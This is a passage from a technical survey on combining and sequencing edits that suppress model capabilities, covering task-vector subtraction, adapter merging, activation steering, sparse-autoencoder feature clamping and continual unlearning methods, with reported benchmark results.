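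## Combining edits made separately for each target

A developer who makes separate edits for virology, cybersecurity and chemistry could use those three edits to produce all eight combinations of suppressed and retained capabilities. Joint training would take seven runs, one for every combination except the unedited model. Three edits are enough only if they still work when the developer applies them together.

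### Subtracting a task vector

The usual edit to store is a *task vector*, the weights of a model fine-tuned on a task minus the weights it started from. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, found that adding this vector to a model improves it at the task and subtracting it makes the model worse. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_k$ for the weights after fine-tuning on target $k$,

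$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\tau_k.$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and the developer chooses it by testing. The subtraction needs no training data or gradients, but the fine-tuning before it is more awkward. To suppress virology, a developer must first train a copy of the model to be better at virology, and then keep that copy secure.

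Early results were good. In the largest of three CLIP models, which match images to text, subtracting the vector for one of eight image tasks lowered accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%, and a random change of the same size lowered it at least as much. In GPT-2 Large, a language model, subtracting a vector trained on toxic comments cut toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9.

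In these experiments, Ilharco and colleagues subtracted one vector at a time and tested sums of vectors only for adding abilities. A single model with two vectors added reached 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and one with all eight added reached 91.2%.

### When a sum keeps each effect

To suppress several targets, the developer subtracts the sum of their vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\tau_k.$$

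The second-order approximation used earlier shows what happens to a retained task R when there are two targets:

$$\Delta L_R(\text{A and B}) \approx \Delta L_R(\text{A}) + \Delta L_R(\text{B}) + \alpha_A\alpha_B\,\tau_A^{\top} H_R\,\tau_B.$$

The last part is the cross term described earlier. Without it, the total damage is the sum of the damage from each edit. The same formula applies to target A itself, with $L_A$ and $H_A$ in place of $L_R$ and $H_R$. Subtracting B's vector leaves the suppression of A unchanged if B's vector alone doesn't affect A and the cross term is zero. There is one cross term with two targets, three with three targets, and ten with five.

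The cross term can be nonzero even when the task vectors are orthogonal. Suppose the loss on R is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ and both weights start at 1, so the loss is zero. Let $\tau_A = (1, 0)$ and $\tau_B = (0, 1)$, which are orthogonal. Subtracting either vector raises the loss to 0.5, but subtracting both raises it to 2, twice the sum of the single effects. When only one weight is removed, the other partly makes up for it, but the joint edit removes both.

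Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state a condition under which such sums work. They treat the model's output as a linear function of small weight changes, which rules out cross terms in the output. B's vector then has no effect on task A if

$$\tau_B \cdot J(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ from task A},$$

where $J(x)$ is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the weights. This condition compares B's vector with the gradients on A's data, not with A's vector. To get from one to the other, Liu and colleagues assume that $J(x)$ points in roughly the same direction as $\tau_A$. That assumption may fail, because a task vector is the total of many training steps on many examples, and the gradient for one input can point elsewhere.

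The condition is also stricter than a developer needs when A and B are both targets, since harm to A from B's vector is then welcome. The edits must instead avoid harming the tasks the developer wants to keep. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) analyses this requirement for two binary classification tasks in a transformer. It proves that a multiplier can remove one task and preserve the other only if the two tasks are weakly correlated.

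### An audit of ten robot skills

The most detailed test of subtracting several vectors at once comes from robotics. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) edited a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy is built on a vision-language model and has about 1.4 billion weights, half a billion of them in its language model. It could perform ten household tasks in simulation, such as opening a drawer or putting a wine bottle on a cabinet.

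For each skill, the team fine-tuned an expert from a shared starting model and computed its task vector. They subtracted that vector from the policy that knew all ten skills, then tested every skill 20 times. The unedited policy succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts, depending on the skill.

At $\alpha = 1$, five of the ten subtractions lowered their targets to 15% or less and left the other nine skills with 57.8% of their original success on average. Three subtractions failed to suppress their targets, and two reduced every skill to zero. The damage was uneven in an initial test with four skills, for which the table gives success in percent.

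| Vector subtracted | Open middle drawer | Bowl on stove | Wine bottle on cabinet | Bowl into top drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Open middle drawer | 0 | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Bowl on stove | 20 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl into top drawer | 55 | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| Random change of equal length | 75 | 95 | 85 | 40 |

The damage is asymmetric. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector lowered the wine-bottle skill by 85 points, while subtracting the wine-bottle vector lowered the middle-drawer skill by only 30. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove left that skill at 100% but badly damaged the other three.

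Wang, Guo and colleagues drew the damage among eight of the ten skills as a directed graph, leaving out the two whose subtraction destroyed everything. An arrow runs from one skill to another if subtracting the first lowered success on the second by at least 50 points. Subtraction could suppress five of the eight skills, and all 14 arrows run between those five, out of a possible 20. The three resistant skills have no outgoing arrows because the team drew arrows only from skills it had successfully suppressed.

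Putting the bowl into the top drawer had the most connections. This may be partly because the skill is fragile. Even a random change lowered its success rate from 95% to 40%.

### What happened when several skills went at once

The team then subtracted the vectors of the five suppressible skills cumulatively, scaling each of the $k$ vectors by $1/\sqrt{k}$. Because the vectors are nearly orthogonal, their lengths combine approximately by the Pythagorean theorem, so the total change stays about as long as a single vector at full strength.

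| Skills subtracted | Strength of each vector | Success on targets (%) | Success on other skills (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The set of other skills changes from row to row, but the collapse is too large for that to explain it. Without cross terms, the curvature part of the damage at these strengths would be the average of the damage from the single subtractions. The single subtractions left the other skills at 44% to 64%.

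At full strength, the excess collateral loss was very large. Subtracting either the middle-drawer vector or the wine-bottle vector alone left the bowl-on-stove skill at 100%, but subtracting both reduced it to 0%. (Subtracting the two stored vectors one after the other gives the same weights as subtracting their sum.) However, the joint change was about 1.4 times as long as either vector, and subtracting a single vector at a strength of 1.5 also reduced every skill to 0%. Length could therefore explain much of this result, but it could not explain the collapse in the table.

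Half strength worked better for the same pair, in a version that also removed some overlap between the vectors. Applied separately at that strength, the two subtractions left their targets at about 55% and 80%. Applied together, they left them at 15% to 25% and 35% to 40%, with the bowl-on-stove skill still at 100%. Each edit therefore helped suppress the other's target. Bowl-on-stove is an unusually robust skill, however, so its survival is weak evidence that other skills were preserved. A useful setting for this pair may lie between 0.5 and 0.71, where the paper reports no results.

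A joint edit can also suppress a skill that a separate edit fails to suppress. Subtracting the bowl-on-stove and top-drawer vectors together at full strength reduced the bowl-on-stove skill to zero, but it also reduced both control skills to zero.

Most of these results come from one set of trained experts. When the team trained the middle-drawer expert three times, subtracting its vector at $\alpha = 1$ left the skill at 0%, 70% and 5%, so a developer would have to recalibrate $\alpha$ after each training run.

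### Why near-orthogonal vectors did not guarantee safety

The average cosine between the ten skills' vectors was 0.011, and no pair exceeded 0.018. Three other sets of robot tasks had similar averages (0.013 to 0.014), but after subtracting one skill's vector, average success on the skills that should have survived ranged from 5.8% to 61.7%. Across 56 ordered pairs of skills in the main set, the cosine was almost uncorrelated with the damage (−0.03).

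The cosine between two edits doesn't measure how sensitive a third skill is to either of them, as the two-weight example shows. It can also miss a direct overlap within a layer. Suppose two edits to a weight matrix take effect on the same pattern of input activations, but one changes the layer's first output and the other changes its second. The edits change different entries of the matrix, so their cosine is zero, yet any skill that uses this pattern gets both changes. *Unmerge* (2026) cites work that traces interference between task vectors to a layer's inputs, which fits this explanation.

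Averaging over a billion weights may also have hidden overlap between the vectors. The cosines of 0.011 to 0.014 cover only the vision-language part of the policy. In the much smaller part that produces movements, the vectors had a cosine of about 0.26. When the team subtracted the middle-drawer vector from the vision-language part alone, success on the drawer skill still fell to zero, but average success on three other skills was 70%, versus 38% when they edited every part. Editing the movement part therefore contributed to the damage to the other skills, although that part accounts for very little of the vector's length.

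Even a provable guarantee for near-orthogonal vectors depends on small edits. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) bounds the harm to task $j$ from subtracting another task's vector by

$$L_j\,C\left(\tfrac{3}{2} + \epsilon\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest cosine between task vectors, $L_j$ is a constant for the task, and $C$ is small if fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. With perfectly orthogonal vectors, $\epsilon$ is zero, but the bound is still $1.5\,L_j C$. Reducing the cosine from 0.01 to zero would lower it by less than 1%.

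This also explains why projection didn't fix the robot policy. The team tried making the two vectors orthogonal to each other and, separately, to those of retained skills. At full strength, both versions reduced the two targets and the control to zero, as the plain sum had. For two vectors of equal length with cosine $c$, removing from each its overlap with the other multiplies their sum by $1 - c$. At a cosine of 0.011, the edit keeps its direction and becomes about 1% shorter.

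Projection could matter more for closely related abilities. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes UNLEARN, a method that removes the part of a target's edit shared with related tasks before subtracting the edit. This protects chemistry when virology is the only target. If both are targets, subtracting the plain sum of their edits subtracts the shared part twice, while protecting each target from the other's edit may leave much of the shared part in place.

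Robot skills are a harsh test because one wrong movement changes every later input to the policy. Small errors can accumulate until an attempt fails, whereas a model answers a multiple-choice question in one step. But accumulation alone would not explain why a skill that stayed at 100% after each of two separate edits fell to 0% under the joint edit. A long hacking task is more like a robot task than a WMDP question, so multiple-choice scores might not reveal this kind of failure in a language model.

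### Training vectors to be orthogonal

Liu and colleagues try to prevent interference when each vector is first trained. Their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_l \left\lVert (\Delta W_l)^{\top} \Delta W_l - I \right\rVert^2,$$

where $\Delta W_l$ is the change to the weight matrix of layer $l$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when the columns of each change are orthogonal to each other and have length one. Liu and colleagues argue that this also pushes the vectors of different tasks towards right angles, and their measurements on CLIP models agree. Unlike the penalty that Huang and colleagues place on overlapping subspaces, OrthoReg doesn't need the other tasks during training, so a developer can prepare each edit separately.

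The table shows results for removing one of the eight image tasks at a time from the largest CLIP model. Every edit had to keep at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The figures are average accuracy on the removed task, in percent, so lower is better. The original model scored 64.5%.

| Way of fine-tuning | Without OrthoReg | With OrthoReg |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| Attention layers only | 24.9 | 14.7 |
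| Linearised model | 8.4 | 8.4 |

OrthoReg helped most when fine-tuning changed only the attention layers. But the linearised model, a first-order approximation of the network, did far better than either alternative, and adding OrthoReg did not improve it. This fits the explanation above, because an output that is linear in the weights has no curvature to produce cross terms. Linearising can double memory use and make training take two to three times as long.

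Liu and colleagues combined all eight vectors only by adding them, so these experiments don't show whether OrthoReg makes joint suppression safe. Accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 84.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 88.2%. This result is mildly encouraging for suppression because the cross term is the same whether the developer adds both vectors or subtracts both. But the first-order effects reverse, so a vector that improves a neighbouring task when added will tend to harm it when subtracted.

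### The cost of a stronger edit

A developer whose combined edit leaves a target partly intact may be tempted to increase the multiplier. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured what this costs in vision models. Their method records how fine-tuning one model changes the similarity between images and text labels, then finds a matrix $A$ that produces the same change in another model. To remove the task, it multiplies the second model's last weight matrix by $I - \lambda A$, where $\lambda$ is the strength. They removed one task at a time, and these are the average accuracies in percent:

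| Strength $\lambda$ | Removed task | CIFAR-100 (retained) | ImageNet (retained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 71.9 | 63.1 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 58.9 | 47.0 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 34.2 | 21.6 |

Raising the strength from 0 to 1 lowered the score on the removed task by 33 points and the score on CIFAR-100, a test of everyday object recognition, by 5. Raising it from 2 to 4 lowered the removed task's score by only 8 more points but lowered CIFAR-100's by 25. Guessing would score roughly 5% on average across the eight tasks, so there was little left to remove by then. Park and Cho point out that their objective has no term for protecting other tasks, so nothing limits the damage to them once the target is gone. They recommend the smallest strength that achieves the desired suppression.

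Because every edit changes the same linear layer, the matrices for several tasks add up exactly. This eliminates the cross terms that come from interactions between edits in different layers, but a matrix made for one task still moves the images of another. When Park and Cho added two abilities to a model at once, each scored 1.3 to 1.5 points lower than when added alone.

The damage to retained tasks grew with the number of edits. In one CLIP model, adding one ability lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 1.3 points and adding eight lowered it by 15.3. Dividing the edit strength by eight removed the damage but reduced the average gain on the eight tasks from 11.2 points to 4.1. Another model lost only 3.2 points with eight edits at the original strength, so the damage depends heavily on the model. Park and Cho did not repeat this test with eight removals.

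### Merging low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter is easier to store than a full task vector. If a developer has trained one adapter to suppress virology and another to suppress cybersecurity, each weight matrix becomes

$$W + B_A A_A + B_B A_B.$$

Two adapters of rank 2 combine into one of rank 4 at most, with no approximation. The developer must add the products, however. Adding the thin matrices first gives

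$$(B_A + B_B)(A_A + A_B) = B_A A_A + B_B A_B + B_A A_B + B_B A_A,$$

and the last two products are changes that neither training run tested. Even the correct sum can cause interference, because each adapter learned to limit its damage to the original model rather than to a model that the other adapter had already changed.

A comparison by Park and Cho suggests that training one adapter for all the tasks does less damage than combining separate edits. They added pairs of abilities to vision models, either by summing two separately computed matrices or by training a single adapter on both tasks. Summing the matrices raised accuracy to 79.1% on the first task and 72.7% on the second, but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points. The joint adapter reached 79.5% and 76.7%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, the adapter could change every attention layer, whereas the matrices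 changed only the last layer, so joint training may not explain the whole difference. The adapter took about ten minutes to train per pair, while adding two stored matrices took almost no time.

*Unmerge* describes NegMerge, a method that makes several task vectors for one forget set and merges them according to whether their signs agree. This can make the edit for one target more reliable, but it doesn't test whether edits for different targets are compatible. *Unmerge* instead starts with a merged vector and learns which part of it to subtract. The 24 adapters that Fu and colleagues trained, one for each ability, would be well suited to a direct test of merging, which could also include a comparison with removable modules built during pretraining.

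### Steering several behaviours

A developer can also leave the weights alone and add a *steering vector*, a list of numbers, to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made one by running Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 questions with two possible answers each. They averaged the difference between the model's activations after the answer that matched a behaviour and after the one that didn't. Adding this vector should make the behaviour more common, and subtracting it should make the behaviour rarer.

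They studied five behaviours: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration and political sycophancy. These are tendencies in the model's answers rather than abilities. When applied alone, four of the five vectors worked in both directions, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

The researchers first merged all five vectors into one and applied it at a single layer, trying eight combinations of averaging or summing, weighting or not weighting, and adding or subtracting. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. Some settings had the opposite of the intended effect, and others made the model give nearly the same answer to every question. Averaging applies only a fifth of each vector, while summing applies every vector in full but can push the activations far outside their normal range.

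Van der Weij and colleagues got better results by keeping the vectors separate and applying one at each of layers 11 to 15. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking responded about as strongly as when steered alone, but agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and erratically. Accuracy at predicting the next word fell by only a couple of percentage points at moderate strength.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the separate vectors, because the researchers tried 81 strengths for them and only eight settings for the merged one. The vectors are also not fully separate, since each layer adds its output to a running total and a vector added at layer 11 is still largely present at layer 15. Unlike with the merged vector, though, the layers in between can respond to the early vectors before the later ones are added.

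In a separate experiment on abilities, van der Weij and colleagues steered the same model away from programming. At the best layer, a 10% relative fall in accuracy on code came with a 3% fall on ordinary text, and a 40% fall came with a 20% fall. They say selective pruning is substantially more effective. They did not combine programming with a second ability.

### Blocking several topics with sparse-autoencoder features

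A steering vector affects how the model processes every text, but an edit can also depend on what the text is about. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few *features* chosen from many thousands. Some features correspond to recognisable topics. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) used such features to suppress knowledge of biology in two small Gemma models with about 2 billion weights each. Whenever a chosen feature became active, the method set it to a fixed negative value.

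The negative value was essential. One feature was active on text about evolution, mutations and selective pressure. Setting it to zero did not change the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which still had a probability above 99%. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with the same confidence.

Conditional edits combine differently from task vectors. If $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction in the activations and $-c$ is the chosen value, the total change at one word is

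$$\Delta h = -\sum_{i\,:\,z_i > 0} (c + z_i)\,d_i.$$

The edit has no effect on a text in which none of the chosen features is active, however many features are on the list. The risk is that some features may activate on unrelated text. Farrell and colleagues considered only features active on less than about 1% of words in ordinary text, but ten such features could together affect nearly 10% of words, and fifty could affect nearly half.

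In the larger test, choosing 10 features added less loss on general web text than choosing 20 or 50, for the same suppression. Farrell and colleagues compared this method with RMU, the fine-tuning method used for the WMDP experiments. At similar levels of suppression, intervening on the features added less loss on web text than RMU did, but it did more damage to performance on questions about unrelated subjects such as history and geography. They conclude that blocking several topics together this way has side effects similar to or larger than RMU's.

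All the topics came from WMDP's biology test, so the experiment shows that one edit can cover several areas of biology, but it does not show that one edit can suppress biology and cybersecurity together. The researchers also tested only questions that the original model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model.

In one of the two models, replacing the features' directions with random ones worked just as well. The chosen features may mainly have detected biology there, and any large disturbance may have been enough to spoil the answer. If so, combining targets depends more on how accurately the features detect each topic than on the angles between their directions.

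More specific features might reduce false alarms, and Farrell and colleagues suggest trying larger autoencoders. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), covers when to change a feature, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) covers how many features an autoencoder should have. Like Key Space Detection, steering and blocking features only hide abilities, because they leave the weights unchanged.

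## Suppressing targets one after another

A developer may not know every target at the start. Suppose a company suppresses virology before it releases a model, and tests a year later show that the model also gives too much help with offensive cybersecurity. The company can go back to the original model and suppress both abilities together, or it can suppress cybersecurity in the model that has already lost virology. Researchers call the second approach *continual* or *sequential unlearning*.

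Almost all the evidence on sequences comes from removing invented authors, news articles and books rather than abilities. A typical *request* (one batch of material to forget) covers a few people or a single book, and an experiment may have five requests or 300. A developer suppressing abilities would have perhaps three targets, each much broader. The requests also resemble one another more than most abilities do, because questions about one invented author look much like questions about the next. The results are therefore probably a better guide to suppressing virology and then bacteriology than to suppressing virology and then hacking. But whatever the targets are, each update after the first starts from weights that earlier suppression has changed, which causes most of the difficulties below.

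### What differs from a joint run

If $F_k$ is the forget set of request $k$ and $R$ is the retain set, a sequence produces the weights

$$\theta_k = U(\theta_{k-1}, F_k, R),$$

where $U$ is the unlearning method. A joint run starts from $\theta_0$ and uses all the forget sets at once. Most researchers also assume that the earlier forget sets are gone by step $k$, since a company that must delete someone's data can hardly keep a copy for later training. A developer who suppresses abilities can usually keep the old forget sets, though storing a collection of hazardous texts carries its own risk. Without them, the program can't rebalance the targets or repair an earlier suppression that has weakened.

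Subtracting stored task vectors gives the same weights in any order, as noted earlier. Order starts to matter when each update depends on the model it is applied to. After one step of gradient ascent on target A and then one on target B, the weights are approximately

$$\theta_0 + s\,g_A + s\,g_B + s^2 H_B\, g_A.$$

The last term appears because suppressing A changes B's gradient. In the reverse order it is $s^2 H_A\, g_B$, and a single joint step has neither term. These terms are small for one small step but can become large over a whole run.

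### Accumulative decline and cascading degradation

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that suppressing targets one after another damages a model. In *accumulative decline*, every request reduces performance on the retained tasks, and these losses add up. In *cascading degradation*, earlier requests partly erase material that the developer has not yet targeted, so training of the usual strength is excessive when the developer does target it.

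They looked for both effects in TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They used NPO with a retain loss to remove five groups of these invented people in turn. The probability of the correct answers about later groups dropped substantially before training reached those groups. They also compared each step of the sequence with a separate run that removed the same group from the original model. Both reached similar levels of forgetting, but general performance fell further in the sequence at each step, and the gap widened.

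That comparison doesn't isolate cascading degradation, because curvature alone could produce the same pattern. If the retained loss rises with the square of the distance from the original weights, and every request moves the weights equally far in the same direction, the second request raises the loss three times as much as the first, and the third raises it five times as much. This would happen even if every request received the right amount of training.

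Wuerkaixi and colleagues also prove a result about logistic regression, a simple model that assigns a probability $p$ to each example's correct label. They consider two datasets of $n$ examples, where each example is paired with one in the other dataset that has the same label and a similar input. If gradient ascent runs for $T$ steps on one dataset and then on the other, the weights move farther on the second dataset than if the model had unlearned that dataset alone, with distance measured by the change in the model's scores on the examples. The excess is at least $TC\sqrt{n}$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the data. As in language models, an example has a larger effect on the gradient ascent update when the model already finds it improbable. Here the effect is proportional to $1-p$, so if unlearning an example's counterpart has lowered $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5, the effect is five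 times as large.

However, the proof assumes a fixed number of steps. A developer who tests each target before training on it, and stops once performance reaches chance, would use fewer steps on a half-suppressed target. Overlap between targets would then reduce the training needed, much as it can in a joint run. NPO makes part of this adjustment automatically, but only while it compares the current model with the original one. If the developer resets the point of comparison to the latest model at each request, training restarts at full strength even on a half-suppressed target.

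### Five requests in a row

Wuerkaixi and colleagues ran their main test on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with five successive requests, each to forget four invented authors. The table shows *model utility* after each request, which is the harmonic mean of scores on retained authors, real authors, world facts and a set of general sentences to complete, so one very low score pulls the figure down. It started at 0.5237. The last column gives the overlap (ROUGE) between the model's answers about the fifth group and the correct answers. This overlap was 0.98 at the start, and the researchers treat about 0.35 as sufficient forgetting.

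| Method | Request 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overlap, fifth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.4766 | 0.4427 | 0.3494 | 0.2253 | 0.0812 | 0.10 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.4823 | 0.4470 | 0.3814 | 0.3087 | 0.1841 | 0.32 |
| Task vectors | 0.4825 | 0.4578 | 0.3866 | 0.3253 | 0.2963 | 0.30 |
| ALKN | 0.5128 | 0.4853 | 0.4627 | 0.4578 | 0.4534 | 0.33 |

With NPO, the first request lowered utility by 0.041 and the fifth lowered it by 0.125. Utility ended at 0.184, whereas five losses the size of the first would have left it at 0.317. The damage from task vectors was much closer to additive, with utility ending at 0.296 compared with 0.318 by the same calculation.

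Gradient ascent shows the uneven training expected from cascading degradation. The overlap was still 0.57 for the first group of authors but only 0.10 for the last, so the method suppressed too little at the beginning and too much at the end, even though Wuerkaixi and colleagues adjusted the learning rates of the competing methods along the sequence to prevent a collapse.

High utility can also mean that little was forgotten. NPO without a retain loss finished with a utility of 0.3817, twice that of NPO with one, but its overlap for the first group was 0.84.

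### How ALKN limits the damage

Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose ALKN (adaptive localisation of knowledge negation), a form of task-vector subtraction. It makes each vector by fine-tuning the model as it stands after the previous request. If earlier requests have partly erased the material to be removed, fine-tuning first teaches it to the model again, which can make the vector long and the subtraction too strong. ALKN changes the fine-tuning in three ways.

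*Entropic soft labels* reduce the training on words that the model already finds improbable. Before fine-tuning, the program records the probability $p$ of each correct next word and multiplies that word's loss by

$$\tilde y = \sigma\big(a(p - 1)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $a$ sets how sharply the weight falls. With $a = 4$, a word the model is sure of has a weight of 0.5, and a word with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.027.

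*Dynamic gradient sparsity* narrows the set of weights that training can change, from all of them at the start of a request to 30% at the end. The program keeps a running score for each weight and drops the weights with the lowest scores. The score falls for weights that earlier requests used, which steers each request towards a different part of the network. The published rule also raises the score when the forget and retain gradients have the same sign, but subtracting the vector at such a weight should increase the retained loss, so the sign in the rule may be a misprint.

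*Adaptive parameter modulation* gives a lower learning rate to weights that earlier requests changed substantially.

Final utility was 0.4534 with the full method, 0.3351 without the soft labels, 0.3893 without the sparsity, and 0.3768 without the lower learning rates. The reduced versions also forgot more, with overlaps of 0.23 to 0.31 for the fifth group, so some of the lost utility is due to stronger forgetting.

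Longer texts were harder. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget three Harry Potter books in turn, its score on completing general sentences fell from 0.76 to 0.56 with ALKN, to 0.20 with gradient ascent and a retain loss, and to zero with NPO and a retain loss.

### Longer sequences

In *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), Dou, Liu and colleagues removed ten books from Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time. With Mistral-7B, they stopped after six because many of the methods had collapsed by then.

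The size of each request matters as well as the number of requests. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of nine or ten requests on TOFU, each covering 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset's fictional authors. Gradient ascent collapsed at once at all three sizes. NPO started fairly well with the larger requests but got much worse as the sequence went on. The paper's own method trains the model to imitate a copy of itself whose attention is spread more evenly over the text, which weakens recall of particular facts more than grammar. The method's average score for utility and forgetting stayed near 75 out of 100 while the sequence removed 90% of the fictional authors.

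*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested sequences of up to 300 removal requests. A first experiment, using gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B, found that removing everything at once had little effect on accuracy, whereas handling the requests one after another sharply reduced accuracy on both forgotten and retained material after only 25 requests. If each request had its own full training run, the sequence also involved far more updates than the single removal, which would explain part of the difference.

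Xu and colleagues blame overlapping requests, unstable updates and the gradual drift of the weights. Their method, FIT, has a remedy for each:

- It filters out passages that closely resemble material already removed, unless leaving a passage out noticeably changes the model's loss on the request.
- It chooses a gentler unlearning loss when the model's loss is more sensitive to the request's text.
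- It switches off each layer in turn, measures how much the loss on the request changes, and then trains only the quarter of the layers that matter most.

The table gives accuracy in percent after 300 requests. The reference model was never trained on the forgotten texts. "KL" stands for a penalty on changing the model's predictions for retained text. GSM8K is the set of school word problems used earlier.

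| Method | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Qwen3-14B, MMLU | Qwen3-14B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0 | 58.8 | 80.0 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO + KL | 61.2 | 53.0 | 76.5 | 73.1 |
| ALKN | 62.2 | 57.1 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| FIT | 65.6 | 57.0 | 79.2 | 74.3 |

FIT kept MMLU scores within a point of the reference in both models, but the larger model still lost more than ten points on mathematics. The choice of loss seems to matter most for mathematics. When Xu and colleagues used FIT without that choice, Llama-3-8B scored 62.4% on MMLU but only 14.1% on GSM8K.

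The forgotten texts were synthetic passages with personal details, copyrighted-style writing and harmful content such as rumours. Removing 300 short passages is a much smaller change than removing three fields of knowledge. The filter also suits facts better than abilities. If a developer suppressed biology before chemistry, the filter might discard the biochemistry passages as already covered, which is safe only if suppressing biology also suppressed what they contain.

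### Keeping later updates away from earlier ones

In Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, the aim is for each request to leave the earlier forget losses where they were. Movement in either direction is unwelcome. One direction brings back forgotten material, and the other erases it further at a cost to retained tasks. To first order, the earlier losses stay constant if each new update is orthogonal to their gradients. Checking this directly would require the old forget data. *Continual Orthogonal Projection* (COP) uses a stricter condition that doesn't. A layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so a change $\Delta W$ has no effect on an earlier text if $\Delta W x = 0$ for all the inputs which that text produces. After each request, the program finds the main directions of those inputs and stores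 them as the columns of a matrix $V$. It then replaces each later gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - V V^{\top}).$$

If a layer has three inputs and the earlier texts activated only the first, the projection sets the first column of the gradient to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The projection also applies to the gradient of the retain loss, which could otherwise restore capabilities the model had lost.

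COP's condition also rules out overlap within a layer, which can remain even when task vectors are orthogonal. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* proposes a related method for NPO that stores gradients from earlier requests instead of layer inputs.

Belieni and colleagues tested COP on five successive requests, each covering two invented authors. These are the model utilities after the fifth request. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning the model to say that it doesn't know.

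| Method | 1B model, without COP | 1B model, with COP | 3B model, without COP | 3B model, with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.599 | | 0.667 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.224 | 0.566 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.456 | 0.571 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.554 | 0.600 |
| Refusal training | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.056 | 0.477 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original. COP raised final utility in every case but sometimes weakened forgetting. For example, with NPO on the 3B model, the overlap with correct answers over all ten authors was 0.33 with COP and 0.21 without it. With NPO on the 1B model, COP slightly improved forgetting.

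ALKN did badly in the same experiments. Its utility on the 1B model fell to 0.018 by the third request, although Belieni and colleagues tuned every method. This result is hard to reconcile with the results on Phi-1.5 and with its 62.2% on MMLU after 300 requests. ALKN's success may depend heavily on the model and the settings.

Each COP request adds up to 256 protected directions to each layer, and later updates can't use them. A layer with 2,048 inputs would be full after eight requests that each added 256. The 256-direction limit could matter more for abilities than for authors, because an ability such as virology involves far more varied text than two authors do, and 256 directions would probably cover less of it.

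Preserving the suppression of one target could make a related target harder to suppress. If chemistry texts activate mostly the directions that the program protected after suppressing biology, projection removes most of the update needed to suppress chemistry. The guarantee is also only approximate in practice, because the program discards minor directions and the optimiser modifies the gradient after the projection.

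### Whether forgotten material resurfaces during a sequence

A later request could also bring back what an earlier one removed. In *Trajectory-Guided Forget-Recover Network for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that when a method suppresses some of a model's channels (single outputs of a weight matrix), other channels may take over their function. They also point out that every request leaves fewer channels for the retained tasks.

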